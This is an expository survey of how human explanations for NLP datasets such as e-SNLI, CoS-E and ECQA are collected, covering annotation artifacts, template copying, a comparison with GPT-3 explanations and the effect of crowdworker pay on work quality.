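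The recording equipment also introduces errors. In a small control group using one laptop under the same lighting, the webcam's accuracy averaged 54% for people without glasses and 20% for the four who wore them. Readers also seem to stop once they find the answer, which makes answers late in a text harder to recover. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam data cannot yet fully replace high-quality highlights but can be useful where collecting highlights is not feasible.

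## Written explanations: supplied answers, templates and copying

Annotators who write explanations have to compose text rather than select words already on the screen, as they do when highlighting. Requesters have tried to steer that writing in several ways, including by controlling what annotators know before they start. For two widely used English datasets, e-SNLI and CoS-E, annotators were given the answer. e-SNLI covers sentence pairs. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

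### Explaining an answer that someone else chose

Annotators for e-SNLI had to explain why the label they were given was right. CoS-E annotators saw a question, its options and the correct option, and answered the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Both tasks were about the item rather than about the annotator. If an annotator would have chosen a different label, or the same label for a different reason, the data don't show it.

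In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind. The hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter, and the label is neutral. Many readers would assume the woman is the child's mother. The annotator, who knew the label, wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." This is a good argument for the label, but it is weak evidence of how people read the two sentences, because the annotator might have read them differently without the label.

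Requesters can avoid this problem by having people choose the label first and then explain it. But people also give wrong reasons for their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, which an onlooker could do equally well.

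In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), participants looked at pairs of photographed faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure researchers call choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

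These experiments differ greatly from annotation. People choosing among identical stockings have no good reason to report, and people don't need an argument to like a face, but anyone can check an e-SNLI explanation against the two sentences it is about. Some ways of asking also produce better reports than others. In think-aloud studies, people say what is passing through their minds while they solve a problem. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that these reports are good evidence of what people were attending to, because speakers don't have to infer what caused their behaviour. The method is less useful when people recognise an answer at once, because they have little to say aloud. Neither e-SNLI nor CoS-E used it. Their explanations can be sound arguments, but even a fluent and sincere explanation isn't evidence that its writer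 reached the answer that way.

### Writing to fit a label

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI also came from people who were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Gururangan and colleagues show what one SNLI writer produced for a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the writer removed detail and said that there were at least three people on the dock. For the sentence that might be true, the writer invented a purpose, saying that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the false sentence, the writer inserted "not" and said that she was not taking money for them.

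To look for such shortcuts across the dataset, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The ratio divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would if they were unrelated. A high value means the word is a good clue to the label. The researchers also smoothed the counts heavily so rare words did not dominate the list.

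Entailed sentences often had a general word, such as "instrument" where the caption had "guitar". Neutral ones had modifiers and superlatives, such as "sad" and "favorite". Contradictions had "nobody", "never" and "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" was also common in contradictions, probably because many photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue to the label, since the median neutral sentence had nine tokens, whereas 60% of entailed sentences had seven or fewer. Some writers seem to have produced entailed sentences by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed sentences contained no new words, compared with 0.2% of the others.

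Even the strongest clue words were not very frequent, so the classifier that correctly labelled 67% of SNLI without the captions must have relied on many small writing habits. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied source texts, it labelled 53.9% correctly, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly, but they did not test another way of collecting the sentences. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a later experiment in which annotators edited existing hypotheses instead of writing new ones, which reduced the artifacts. Haste is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because language models produce artifacts too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences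 than on SNLI, so the models seem to share patterns of their own. Some of those patterns may still come from the human text the models were trained on.

The artifacts inflated test scores. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that the caption-blind classifier labelled correctly and items it got wrong. Three inference models, which saw the captions, scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the first group and 69.4% to 72.7% on the second. Removing the easy items from the training data would not necessarily help. If a requester deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue to the other two labels. Newer models can still use the old clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only SNLI's hypotheses had an average confidence of 0.84 on contradictions and 0.58 on entailments, and its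 main clues to contradiction were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

### Phrases copied from the instructions

Some of these habits may have come from the example in SNLI's guidelines. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same kind of copying in 14 datasets, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers had written. The instructions contained 8.4 examples on average. The researchers read each dataset's instruction examples, picked out the most common short word pattern, and searched the collected data for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and 60.5% of the items that workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the instruction examples and about 59% of the collected questions asked for the name of a person or thing.

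Questions can share a pattern with the examples shown to annotators without being copied from them. In the part of the dataset MC-TACO about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions, but "how long" is also an obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues therefore compared questions collected with and without examples, for MC-TACO and Quoref. The dominant pattern was substantially less frequent without examples. This comparison is much better evidence of copying than matching phrases alone, although it covers only two datasets.

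A narrow set of phrasings can limit what a model learns. DROP is a dataset of numerical questions, many of which ask how many yards, points or field goals there were. A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Training the model on all the questions eliminated the gap. Parmar and colleagues recommend that requesters show each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, so that no single phrasing dominates.

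Annotators writing explanations can also copy whenever the instructions include a sample answer. The study did not test written explanations, however, so how much they copy is an open question.

### Recognising who wrote an item

Habits can also be specific to one annotator. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets in which a few people had written most of the text. The datasets were MultiNLI, OpenBookQA (a set of science questions) and CommonsenseQA, whose questions CoS-E annotators later explained.

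Adding an identifier for the writer to each item raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A model trained to name the writer from the text alone had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers. F1 reaches 1 only if the model finds all of a writer's items and attributes nobody else's to them. For MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, the scores were below 0.5.

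Models were also sometimes less accurate on work by writers who were not in the training data. Geva and colleagues set aside groups of five less productive writers and trained models on everyone else's work. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for these groups than for random test items. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower for some groups and higher for others.

A model might score poorly on a writer's questions only because they are hard. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive writer's items into the training data, removing other items to keep its size the same. If difficulty were the only cause, this should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but barely changed for MultiNLI. The gain may not be entirely due to style, since one person's questions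 may also share subject matter. Whatever the cause, a test set with the same writers as the training set can make a model look better than it will be with new ones, and the researchers recommend using different people for each.

### How e-SNLI's annotators worked

Camburu and colleagues expected crowdworkers' free text to be hard to check, so they built much of the quality control into the task. Annotators first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then used those words to write an explanation. The rules for each step depended on the label.

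| Label | Highlighting rule | What a correct explanation had to cover | Error rate in the graded sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not repeat | 19.55% |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one relevant point | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | At least one relevant point | 9.38% |

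For neutral pairs, workers could not highlight words in the premise. A hypothesis is neutral when it adds something the premise does not establish, but workers tended to mix up the two sentences. The rule directed them to the added detail.

The browser check also required each explanation to include some words that the annotator had not highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation had to state how the highlighted words were connected. They asked for explanations that made sense without the sentence pair, and preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Each training pair received one explanation, and each validation or test pair received three.

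The researchers then graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations from 0 to 1. An explanation that gave two of three necessary points scored two-thirds. They report an overall error rate of 9.62%. The three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so the overall rate should be close to the average of the rates for each label, which is about 12%. Either the sample contained few entailment pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

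Entailment had the highest error rate partly because its standard was stricter. An annotator who gave one of three points would get full marks for a contradiction but only a third for an entailment. Camburu and colleagues also observe that annotators had an incentive to write less, and that in many entailment pairs the premise already contained most of the hypothesis, which left little to explain.

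### Why templates survived

Some annotators copied the whole premise (P) and the whole hypothesis (H) into a template. They wrote "Just because P doesn't mean H" for neutral pairs, "P implies H" for entailments, and "It can either be P or H" for contradictions. Camburu and colleagues counted such explanations as incorrect because they add no reason.

To find them automatically, the researchers compiled a list of 56 templates. They measured the edit distance between each explanation and each template, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If the distance was less than 10, they had the example annotated again. This filter caught 11% of the explanations.

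The filter could find explanations that repeated the premise and hypothesis almost in full, but a small cut was enough to get past it. In one of the dataset's published examples, the premise is that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The annotator wrote, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This follows the "P implies H" template, but leaving out "in an orange vest" alone takes more than 10 edits.

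The rules may have encouraged templates as well. Annotators had to join their highlighted words with other words, and they had only three relations to express. They could do both with little effort by writing "implies" or "doesn't mean". Camburu and colleagues did not collect explanations without these rules, so the data cannot be used to separate the influence of the rules from that of the task itself.

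Wiegreffe and Marasović report that Camburu and colleagues later found 28 common templates in the finished dataset, each tied to a label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues call the templates a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović agree, and object to discarding explanations just because they follow a template, since other requesters deliberately collect structured explanations, such as chains of facts. They recommend a pilot study of how people explain the task when left to themselves. If the explanations share a structure, they recommend that the requester build it into the form and document it for later users.

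The pickup truck example supports their point. Its explanation follows a template, but it gives leaning over the truck as the reason to think the man is touching it, and leaves out the irrelevant vest. "P implies H" with both sentences copied in full would leave the reader to find that connection. A better filter would check whether an explanation selects relevant details or adds information, but this is harder to automate than measuring edit distance.

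The number of people who produced the templates is also unclear. Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each. That would be more than 5.4 million explanations, but SNLI has only about 570,000 pairs, and most of them received one explanation. The average is probably a misprint for 86. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the 860 figure as a sign that the pool of annotators was too small. Their concern may still be justified, because Camburu and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 403. With an average near 86, a standard deviation that large means that most workers wrote few explanations and some wrote many hundreds.

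### Explanations that give away the answer

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the explanations without the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. This answer leakage is much stronger than the leakage from the hypotheses alone. One likely cause is the stock phrases, since "doesn't mean" nearly always signals a neutral pair. Another is the request for self-contained explanations. "A woman is a person" could explain why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park", or why it contradicts "there is nobody in the park". To write a self-contained explanation of the contradiction, an annotator has to say that the park cannot be empty, which reveals the label.

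SNLI's own artifacts help a model much less in writing an explanation than in predicting a label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a model to explain the label from the hypothesis alone, it got about seven of 100 test items right. A similar model that predicted only the label got 66 right. Camburu and colleagues conclude that it is about ten times harder to rely on artifacts for explanations than for labels. Part of the difference is that writing a correct sentence is harder than picking one of three labels. But seeing the premise still made a large difference, since a similar model that saw both sentences was right about half the time.

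In the first version of CoS-E, which had three options per question, 58% of the explanations contained the correct answer. Only one person explained each question. Rajani and colleagues checked that each annotator had highlighted at least one word in the question and written at least four words that were not simply a piece of the question or of an option. They had annotators redo explanations such as "*answer* is the only option that is correct".

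Rajani and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from these explanations if it also had them at test time.

| What the model saw, besides the answer options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words only | 53.0% |
| Question only | 63.8% |
| Question and explanations that share no words with any option | 67.6% |
| Explanation only | 84.5% |
| Question and explanation | 89.8% |

The model did better with the explanation and no question than with the question and no explanation. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers kept only the 23% of explanations that shared no words with any answer option. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from naming the options, although training on fewer explanations may also have lowered the score. Rajani and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the annotators knew the correct answer, and they use it only to estimate how much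 a good explanation could help.

The explanations were less useful to people than to the model. Workers who saw an explanation without its question chose the right answer only 52% of the time. Some explanations also name wrong options, because annotators argued by elimination, and others are nonsense. Unlike these workers, the model had thousands of examples from which to learn the annotators' habits.

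*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of the nonsense in the second version. In one, the question is what a little girl thought boys had, since she believed nobody should kiss them. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Wiegreffe and Marasović counted repeated text in the same version. "Rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, appears 529 times, probably from one person. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations.

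The browser checks could not have caught most of this. "Rivers flow trough valleys" has four words and doesn't come from the question, so it would pass for a question on any topic. "Health complications" has only two words and should have failed, which suggests the length check did not work or did not apply to everything in the second version.

### One question in CoS-E and ECQA

ECQA covers the same CommonsenseQA questions as CoS-E, but with different instructions. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) reports that ECQA was released to address the quality problems in CoS-E, and that its annotators were told to explain why the correct option was right and why the others were wrong.

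One question asks for the result of applying for a job. The options are anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep, and being employed, which is correct. The CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job", which the annotator made by joining the answer to the last three words of the question. It passes the checks because it has five words and does not appear in the question or in any single option, but it gives no reason for the answer.

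The ECQA annotator wrote, "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." The interview adds a step that links the application to the outcome. The annotator then covered all four wrong options in one sentence, stating only that applying may not lead to them. Yet one of those options, anxiety, is a common result of applying for a job, arguably a more reliable one than being hired, so its rejection is the one a reader would most want explained. The instruction prompted the annotator to mention the other options but not to give a reason for rejecting each one.

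The ECQA explanation also reveals the answer, because any explanation that distinguishes the correct option from the four wrong ones has to. ECQA's instructions can make an explanation more informative without making it suitable for testing whether a model can reason to the answer.

### Crowdworkers compared with GPT-3 in 2021

Wiegreffe and colleagues used these datasets to compare people with GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters. Like the crowdworkers who wrote the human explanations, GPT-3 was given the correct answer and had to justify it. Its prompt included eight to 24 worked examples from a pool of 115. For 250 items from each dataset, three crowdworkers compared GPT-3's explanation with the human one.

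In the first round, the explanations in the prompt came from the dataset's annotators. For the second, the researchers wrote new explanations for the 115 examples.

| Dataset | Crowd examples in prompt: judges preferred crowd / tie / GPT-3 | Researchers' examples in prompt: judges preferred crowd / tie / GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 20.3% / 34.9% / 44.8% | 7.2% / 13.9% / 78.9% |
| ECQA | 52.7% / 12.9% / 34.4% | 44.5% / 9.7% / 45.7% |
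| e-SNLI | 63.6% / 11.6% / 24.8% | 49.6% / 9.7% / 40.7% |

Better examples improved GPT-3's results on every dataset. With examples from CoS-E, it had reproduced the misspelled "rivers flow trough valleys". These results come from a model from the summer of 2021 and are of little use for judging current ones, but they allow a comparison between two ways of collecting human explanations. CoS-E and ECQA cover the same questions. When judges compared explanations from each dataset with those GPT-3 produced from the researchers' examples, they preferred the CoS-E explanation 7.2% of the time and the ECQA explanation 44.5% of the time. The instructions probably contributed to this difference, though the two datasets also had different annotators and quality checks.

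Judges did not always reward what the instructions asked for. In a second study, crowdworkers rated each explanation separately. ECQA explanations averaged 0.6 for new information and GPT-3's averaged 0.1, yet judges found GPT-3's acceptable more often. They often thought ECQA's contained too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not asked judges to consider why the other options were wrong. Across all the explanations, acceptability correlated at only 0.05 with new information and at 0.31 with grammar. A requester who selects explanations by general acceptability could therefore end up with fluent ones that add little. Agreement between judges in the comparisons was low to moderate (alpha between 0.2 and 0.5).

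### Having annotators explain their own labels

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person where possible. If that isn't possible, they suggest at least asking annotators whether they agree with the label they have to explain.

They cite Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a dataset of questions about images, as an example of careful collection. Its annotators wrote a question about an image, answered it and then explained their answer. Nearly every explanation is unique, and they average 16 words. But the annotators had also passed a qualifying test, seen high-quality examples and received feedback every 48 hours, so we can't attribute the quality to their explaining their own answers.

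*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a natural language inference dataset with 122 items and 1,415 explanations. At least ten people labelled each item and explained their choices. People sometimes disagreed because they had interpreted the sentences differently, and sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. A dataset with one supplied label and one explanation per item cannot record either kind of variation.

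VariErr NLI, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues released in 2024, adds a way to separate legitimate disagreement from mistakes. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) describe its two rounds in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*. First, four annotators gave each of about 500 items as many labels as they thought fitted and wrote one sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. Each annotator then judged whether the explanation in every pair, including their own, plausibly supported the label. If an annotator rejects their own explanation on a second reading, the label was probably a mistake. If others accept an explanation for a label they did not choose, the disagreement is probably legitimate.

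The second round tests whether an explanation is a good argument, but it cannot show whether that argument led the annotator to the label, so Nisbett and Wilson's objection still applies. Having people explain their own labels solves only the narrower problem of annotators having to defend answers they don't believe.

Sarumi and colleagues use the dataset to train models that imitate each annotator's explanations separately. Some annotators were much easier to imitate than others. On ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100, the two methods scored 34.1 and 31.3 for one annotator but 17.9 and 19.6 for another. As with the question writers whom Geva and colleagues studied, a model may be learning individual writing habits along with the reasons. The annotator whose wording the models matched best was a German postdoctoral researcher, and the other three were Chinese master's students.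 Four annotators are too few to separate personal style from differences in language or training.

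## Pay, time and rejected work

Crowdworkers usually earn a piece rate, a fixed amount per item, so they earn more per hour by working faster unless the requester rejects their work. Filling in a stock template, pasting nonsense or highlighting one word takes less time than writing a careful explanation.

### What an hour of annotation pays

Let *r* be the piece rate, *t* the seconds spent on each item, and *q* the chance that the requester rejects an item and pays nothing for it. A worker's expected hourly earnings are:

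(3,600 / *t*) × *r* × (1 − *q*)

At Chiang and Lee's rate of $0.08 per text, a worker who takes the expected 40 seconds per text finishes 90 texts an hour and earns $7.20, provided the requester accepts them all. A worker who takes 22 seconds, the average in their fastest group on CoS-E, earns about $13.10 an hour on the same condition.

If the requester accepts all careful work, rushing no longer earns more than careful work once the requester rejects 45% of rushed items (1 − 22/40). Mistakenly rejecting careful work raises this threshold because it reduces what careful workers earn. A requester who rejects 5% of careful work would have to reject about 48% of rushed work.

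Doubling the piece rate to $0.16 doubles both hourly figures, so the break-even point stays at 45% as long as workers can always move on to another item at the same rate. If each worker gets only one item and could otherwise earn $7.20 an hour, the 18 seconds saved by rushing are worth 3.6 cents. That is 45% of an 8-cent payment but only 22.5% of a 16-cent one, so at the higher rate a much smaller risk of rejection makes care worthwhile. On this simple account, higher pay should improve work when items are scarce and do little when they are plentiful.

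Rejections can also disqualify a worker from future jobs. If someone with 1,000 past submissions and a 98% approval rate rushed through 100 more and had 35 rejected, their rate would fall to 95%, too low for the tasks in which Chiang and Lee compared instructions.

But requesters may not reject much. *Boomerang* (2019), a paper on crowd-platform reputation, reports that many requesters never reject work, even terrible work, because they don't want to deal with the complaints. Automatic checks are easier to enforce, but workers can pass them by highlighting the first word or pasting a stock sentence, so *q* stays close to zero. At eight cents an item, a worker who pasted the same sentence every ten seconds would earn $28.80 an hour. If the minimum word count were raised, that worker would paste a longer sentence, and honest workers would have to pad explanations that were already good enough.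 If pay were the only deterrent to rushing, a requester would have to read 45% of the rationales, even if they recognised every careless one on sight.

### Experiments that varied pay

Mason and Watts (2009) paid people a fixed amount per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. In one experiment, people put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order (*The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, The Pennsylvania Gazette). Workers on higher rates did more tasks but no better work (summarised in Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*). Afterwards, workers said the task should have paid more than they had received, and better-paid workers named higher amounts. Mason and Watts also found that paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

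Yin and colleagues think it unsurprising that a higher fixed rate did not improve quality, since a worker gains more by doing the minimum and starting the next task. In their own experiments, each worker did two tasks of the same kind, either clicking a moving target or finding five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents if the worker reached a set standard. When both tasks carried the same bonus, the size of the bonus did not significantly affect the quality of the work or, in the picture task, the time people spent.

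Workers did respond when the bonus changed between the two tasks. Yin and colleagues compared workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents with workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents. After allowing for how each group did on the first pair of pictures, workers who got the raise spent about 95 seconds longer on the second pair but found only 0.3 more differences. Requesters who judge care by time spent would have overestimated the improvement in their work.

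Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) come closest to testing the earnings model in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, because they varied both pay and the fear of rejection. They had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article containing 20 inserted typos for a base payment of $0.50. A third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus, a third were told they would get an extra $1 however well they did, and a third could earn the $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. Ho and colleagues also guaranteed half of each group the base payment if they found at least one typo, which was easy because the first one was always in the opening lines.

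Without that promise, workers in both bonus groups found on average 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 when everyone received the extra dollar. Workers who had the promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got one. The promise made no significant difference in the conditional group, perhaps because workers there already had a clear target.

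Ho and colleagues infer that workers on Mechanical Turk treat ordinary payments as conditional on quality, even when the requester states no standard. The promise may also have lowered quality by telling workers how little they had to do. The result of a second experiment is consistent with this: workers who had to find five typos to earn the bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25% of what others found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were roughly the same, but the workers didn't know the total and the percentage may have sounded harder. If annotators treat a minimum word count in the same way, stating one could make explanations worse, but the proofreading experiment can't show whether they do.

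A $0.05 bonus made hardly any difference, but across the whole range of bonuses, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar offered. Ho and colleagues use the weak effect of small bonuses to explain why Yin's group found no effect of bonus size. The smallest bonus in Yin's study was already four times the base payment, and the study had no group without a bonus for comparison.

In another experiment, workers judged whether 20 pairs of images were identical. Ho and colleagues assigned 800 people to pay conditions before showing them the task, so that a higher rate could not attract a different kind of worker. People paid $1.50 gave more correct answers than people paid $0.50, and those who could earn the extra dollar only by getting 80% right gave the most.

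This seems to contradict Mason and Watts, who found that workers paid a higher fixed rate did more work but not better work. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier tasks were either easy or came with instructions explaining what was expected, whereas their own workers were unsure what would get them paid. The results may also differ because Mason and Watts let people carry on to the next task, whereas Ho's workers did each kind of task once and could not make up for a rejection by doing more.

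### Work that effort can improve

Higher pay can improve a rationale only if more effort would make it better. Ho and colleagues checked whether more effort led to better work by comparing the time workers spent with the quality of their work across four tasks.

| Task | Gain per extra minute spent | Effect of a $1 bonus for good work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | 0.42 typos | 1.3 more typos |
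| Comparing images | 0.17 correct answers | More correct answers than any other pay condition |
| Reading handwriting | No significant relation | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant relation | No significant effect |

In the handwriting task, workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. The speech task left more room, since workers without a bonus got only 75.4% right, but Ho and colleagues think those workers had reached the limit of their ability. They recommend that requesters run a small pilot at a fixed rate and plot time against quality before paying for bonuses. The relation between time and quality is only a correlation, since people who take longer may also be more conscientious in other ways.

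More pay or time probably improves some rationales more than others. An e-SNLI annotator who left points out of an explanation could have added them with more time, but an annotator who doesn't understand a clinical trial can't explain its result however much the requester pays.

These pay experiments measured typos, clicks, sorted pictures and correct answers, not rationales, so any effect of pay on the content of rationales is inferred from other kinds of work. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to different pay rates for the same items, then have graders who didn't know the rates score the rationales. The graders would have to score more than length, because better-paid annotators might simply write more.

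### Requiring an excerpt with each judgment

Asking for a reason also changes the work, even if the requester never reads the reason. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested this on search results. Mechanical Turk workers saw a web page and a description of what someone was searching for, and rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale. In one version they gave only the rating, and in another they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. A third version added reviewers, bringing the total to over 10,000 judgments. The researchers compared the ratings with those of assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search engines.

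| What workers submitted | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of a majority of five | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

The accuracy figures measure only whether workers correctly judged a page as relevant or irrelevant, and agreement is measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. One worker who had to supply an excerpt was almost as accurate as five who did not. The researchers did not use the excerpts to calculate these figures, so requiring them improved the ratings themselves.

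McDonnell and colleagues had expected this because people who have to find evidence may think harder, and because the requirement makes guessing slower. Suppose a random rating takes 5 seconds and an honest one takes 27. At $0.05 each, guessing pays $36 an hour and honest work $6.67, so the requester would have to reject 81% of the guesses to remove the advantage. If the guesser must also find and paste a passage, and each guess then takes 15 seconds in all, the break-even rejection rate drops to 48%. The guessing times are invented, but the break-even rate falls whenever faking a reason takes much longer than faking a label.

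A third possibility is that careless workers went elsewhere. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and pointed out that both versions paid the same, so workers who expected the excerpt to slow them down could have avoided or abandoned that version. Differences in experience don't seem to explain the gain in accuracy. In the data that remained after some was later lost, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among workers who had done fewer than 20 tasks and from 63% to 78.5% among the rest. But the workers who stayed might have differed from those who left in other ways.

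The gain may not extend to written explanations. Kutlu and colleagues describe two experiments with free text. In one, asking people to justify their labels did not by itself make the labels more accurate. In the other, having workers justify and then reconsider their answers helped, but it cost so much that spending the money on more annotators would have produced better labels.

Better ratings also don't guarantee good excerpts. A single passage can show that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page contains nothing useful. For a search about a programme on Minnesota Public Radio, one worker justified "not relevant" by pasting a description of the Adobe Flash Player. Others wrote "N/A". The instructions also offered a fixed sentence to use when a page's text did not help, for example because the page was mostly pictures. Workers used it about 10% of the time, sometimes for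 pages they had rated not relevant.

Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for an excerpt only when a worker rated the page relevant. They decided against it because workers might then have chosen "not relevant" to save time. The same problem could arise in any task where one label needs a longer explanation than another, as entailment did in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues gave annotators the labels, so the extra work couldn't affect the choice of label, but annotators could still save time by leaving points out of their explanations.

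### Two seconds more, or two and a half times as long

Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 27 seconds to rate a page and 29 seconds to rate it and paste an excerpt. *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, the short version of the study by McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, even reports no increase in time in its abstract. But Sullivan and colleagues found that giving highlights took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone.

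Much of the difference probably comes from what each study asked for. A worker deciding whether a page about dogs answers a particular search has to look for a relevant passage anyway, so pasting it adds little work. Readers can often tell that a reviewer hated a film without noting which words told them so. Sullivan's participants then had to go back through the review and mark the supporting words, which takes more work than copying one passage.

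Practice also affects how long a task takes. Sullivan's participants did ten reviews each, whereas the 29-second average covers only workers who completed at least 20 tasks. These workers were only 8% of the total but supplied about half of the judgments. Kutlu and colleagues followed them from their first task and found that they got faster, though more gradually in the excerpt version than in the other. Completion times in the two versions converged only after this learning period, so a requester who hires many people for a few items each would pay for the slow period with every new worker. People who find a task slow are also more likely to leave it, so the times of those who remain are a poor guide to how long a newcomer needs.

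The 2.5-fold figure is therefore a better guide when newcomers highlight thoroughly, and the two-second figure is better when people who do the task repeatedly provide short excerpts. Neither figure applies to written explanations, because annotators have to compose them.

When workers are paid per task, a wrong estimate of how long the task takes changes their hourly wage. If a requester sets a piece rate that works out to $7.20 an hour for labels and then adds highlights without raising it, a worker who needs 2.5 times as long earns $2.88 an hour. McDonnell and colleagues overestimated the extra time in their pilot. Having read that rationales doubled the annotation time in Zaidan's study, they paid $0.10 for a task with an excerpt and $0.05 for one without, then found that experienced workers took about as long on both. In the main study they paid $0.05 for each, or roughly $6 an hour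 for experienced workers.

### Hourly pay, and who does the work

Paying by the hour removes the direct reward for speed, since someone who spends 22 seconds on an item earns the same per hour as someone who spends 40. But it assumes that the requester can tell when people are working, and it may reduce output. Ho and colleagues cite a study of a car-glass company whose workers became significantly more productive when it switched from hourly wages to paying per unit installed. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several payment schemes and found that requesters can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

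Time limits and quotas can undo the benefit of hourly pay. An employer who pays $7.20 an hour and expects 90 items an hour is in effect paying the 8-cent piece rate to anyone who would lose the job by falling behind. If the employer expects 164 items an hour, everyone has to work at the 22-second pace, and careful annotators can't choose to spend more time and earn less, as they could under the piece rate.

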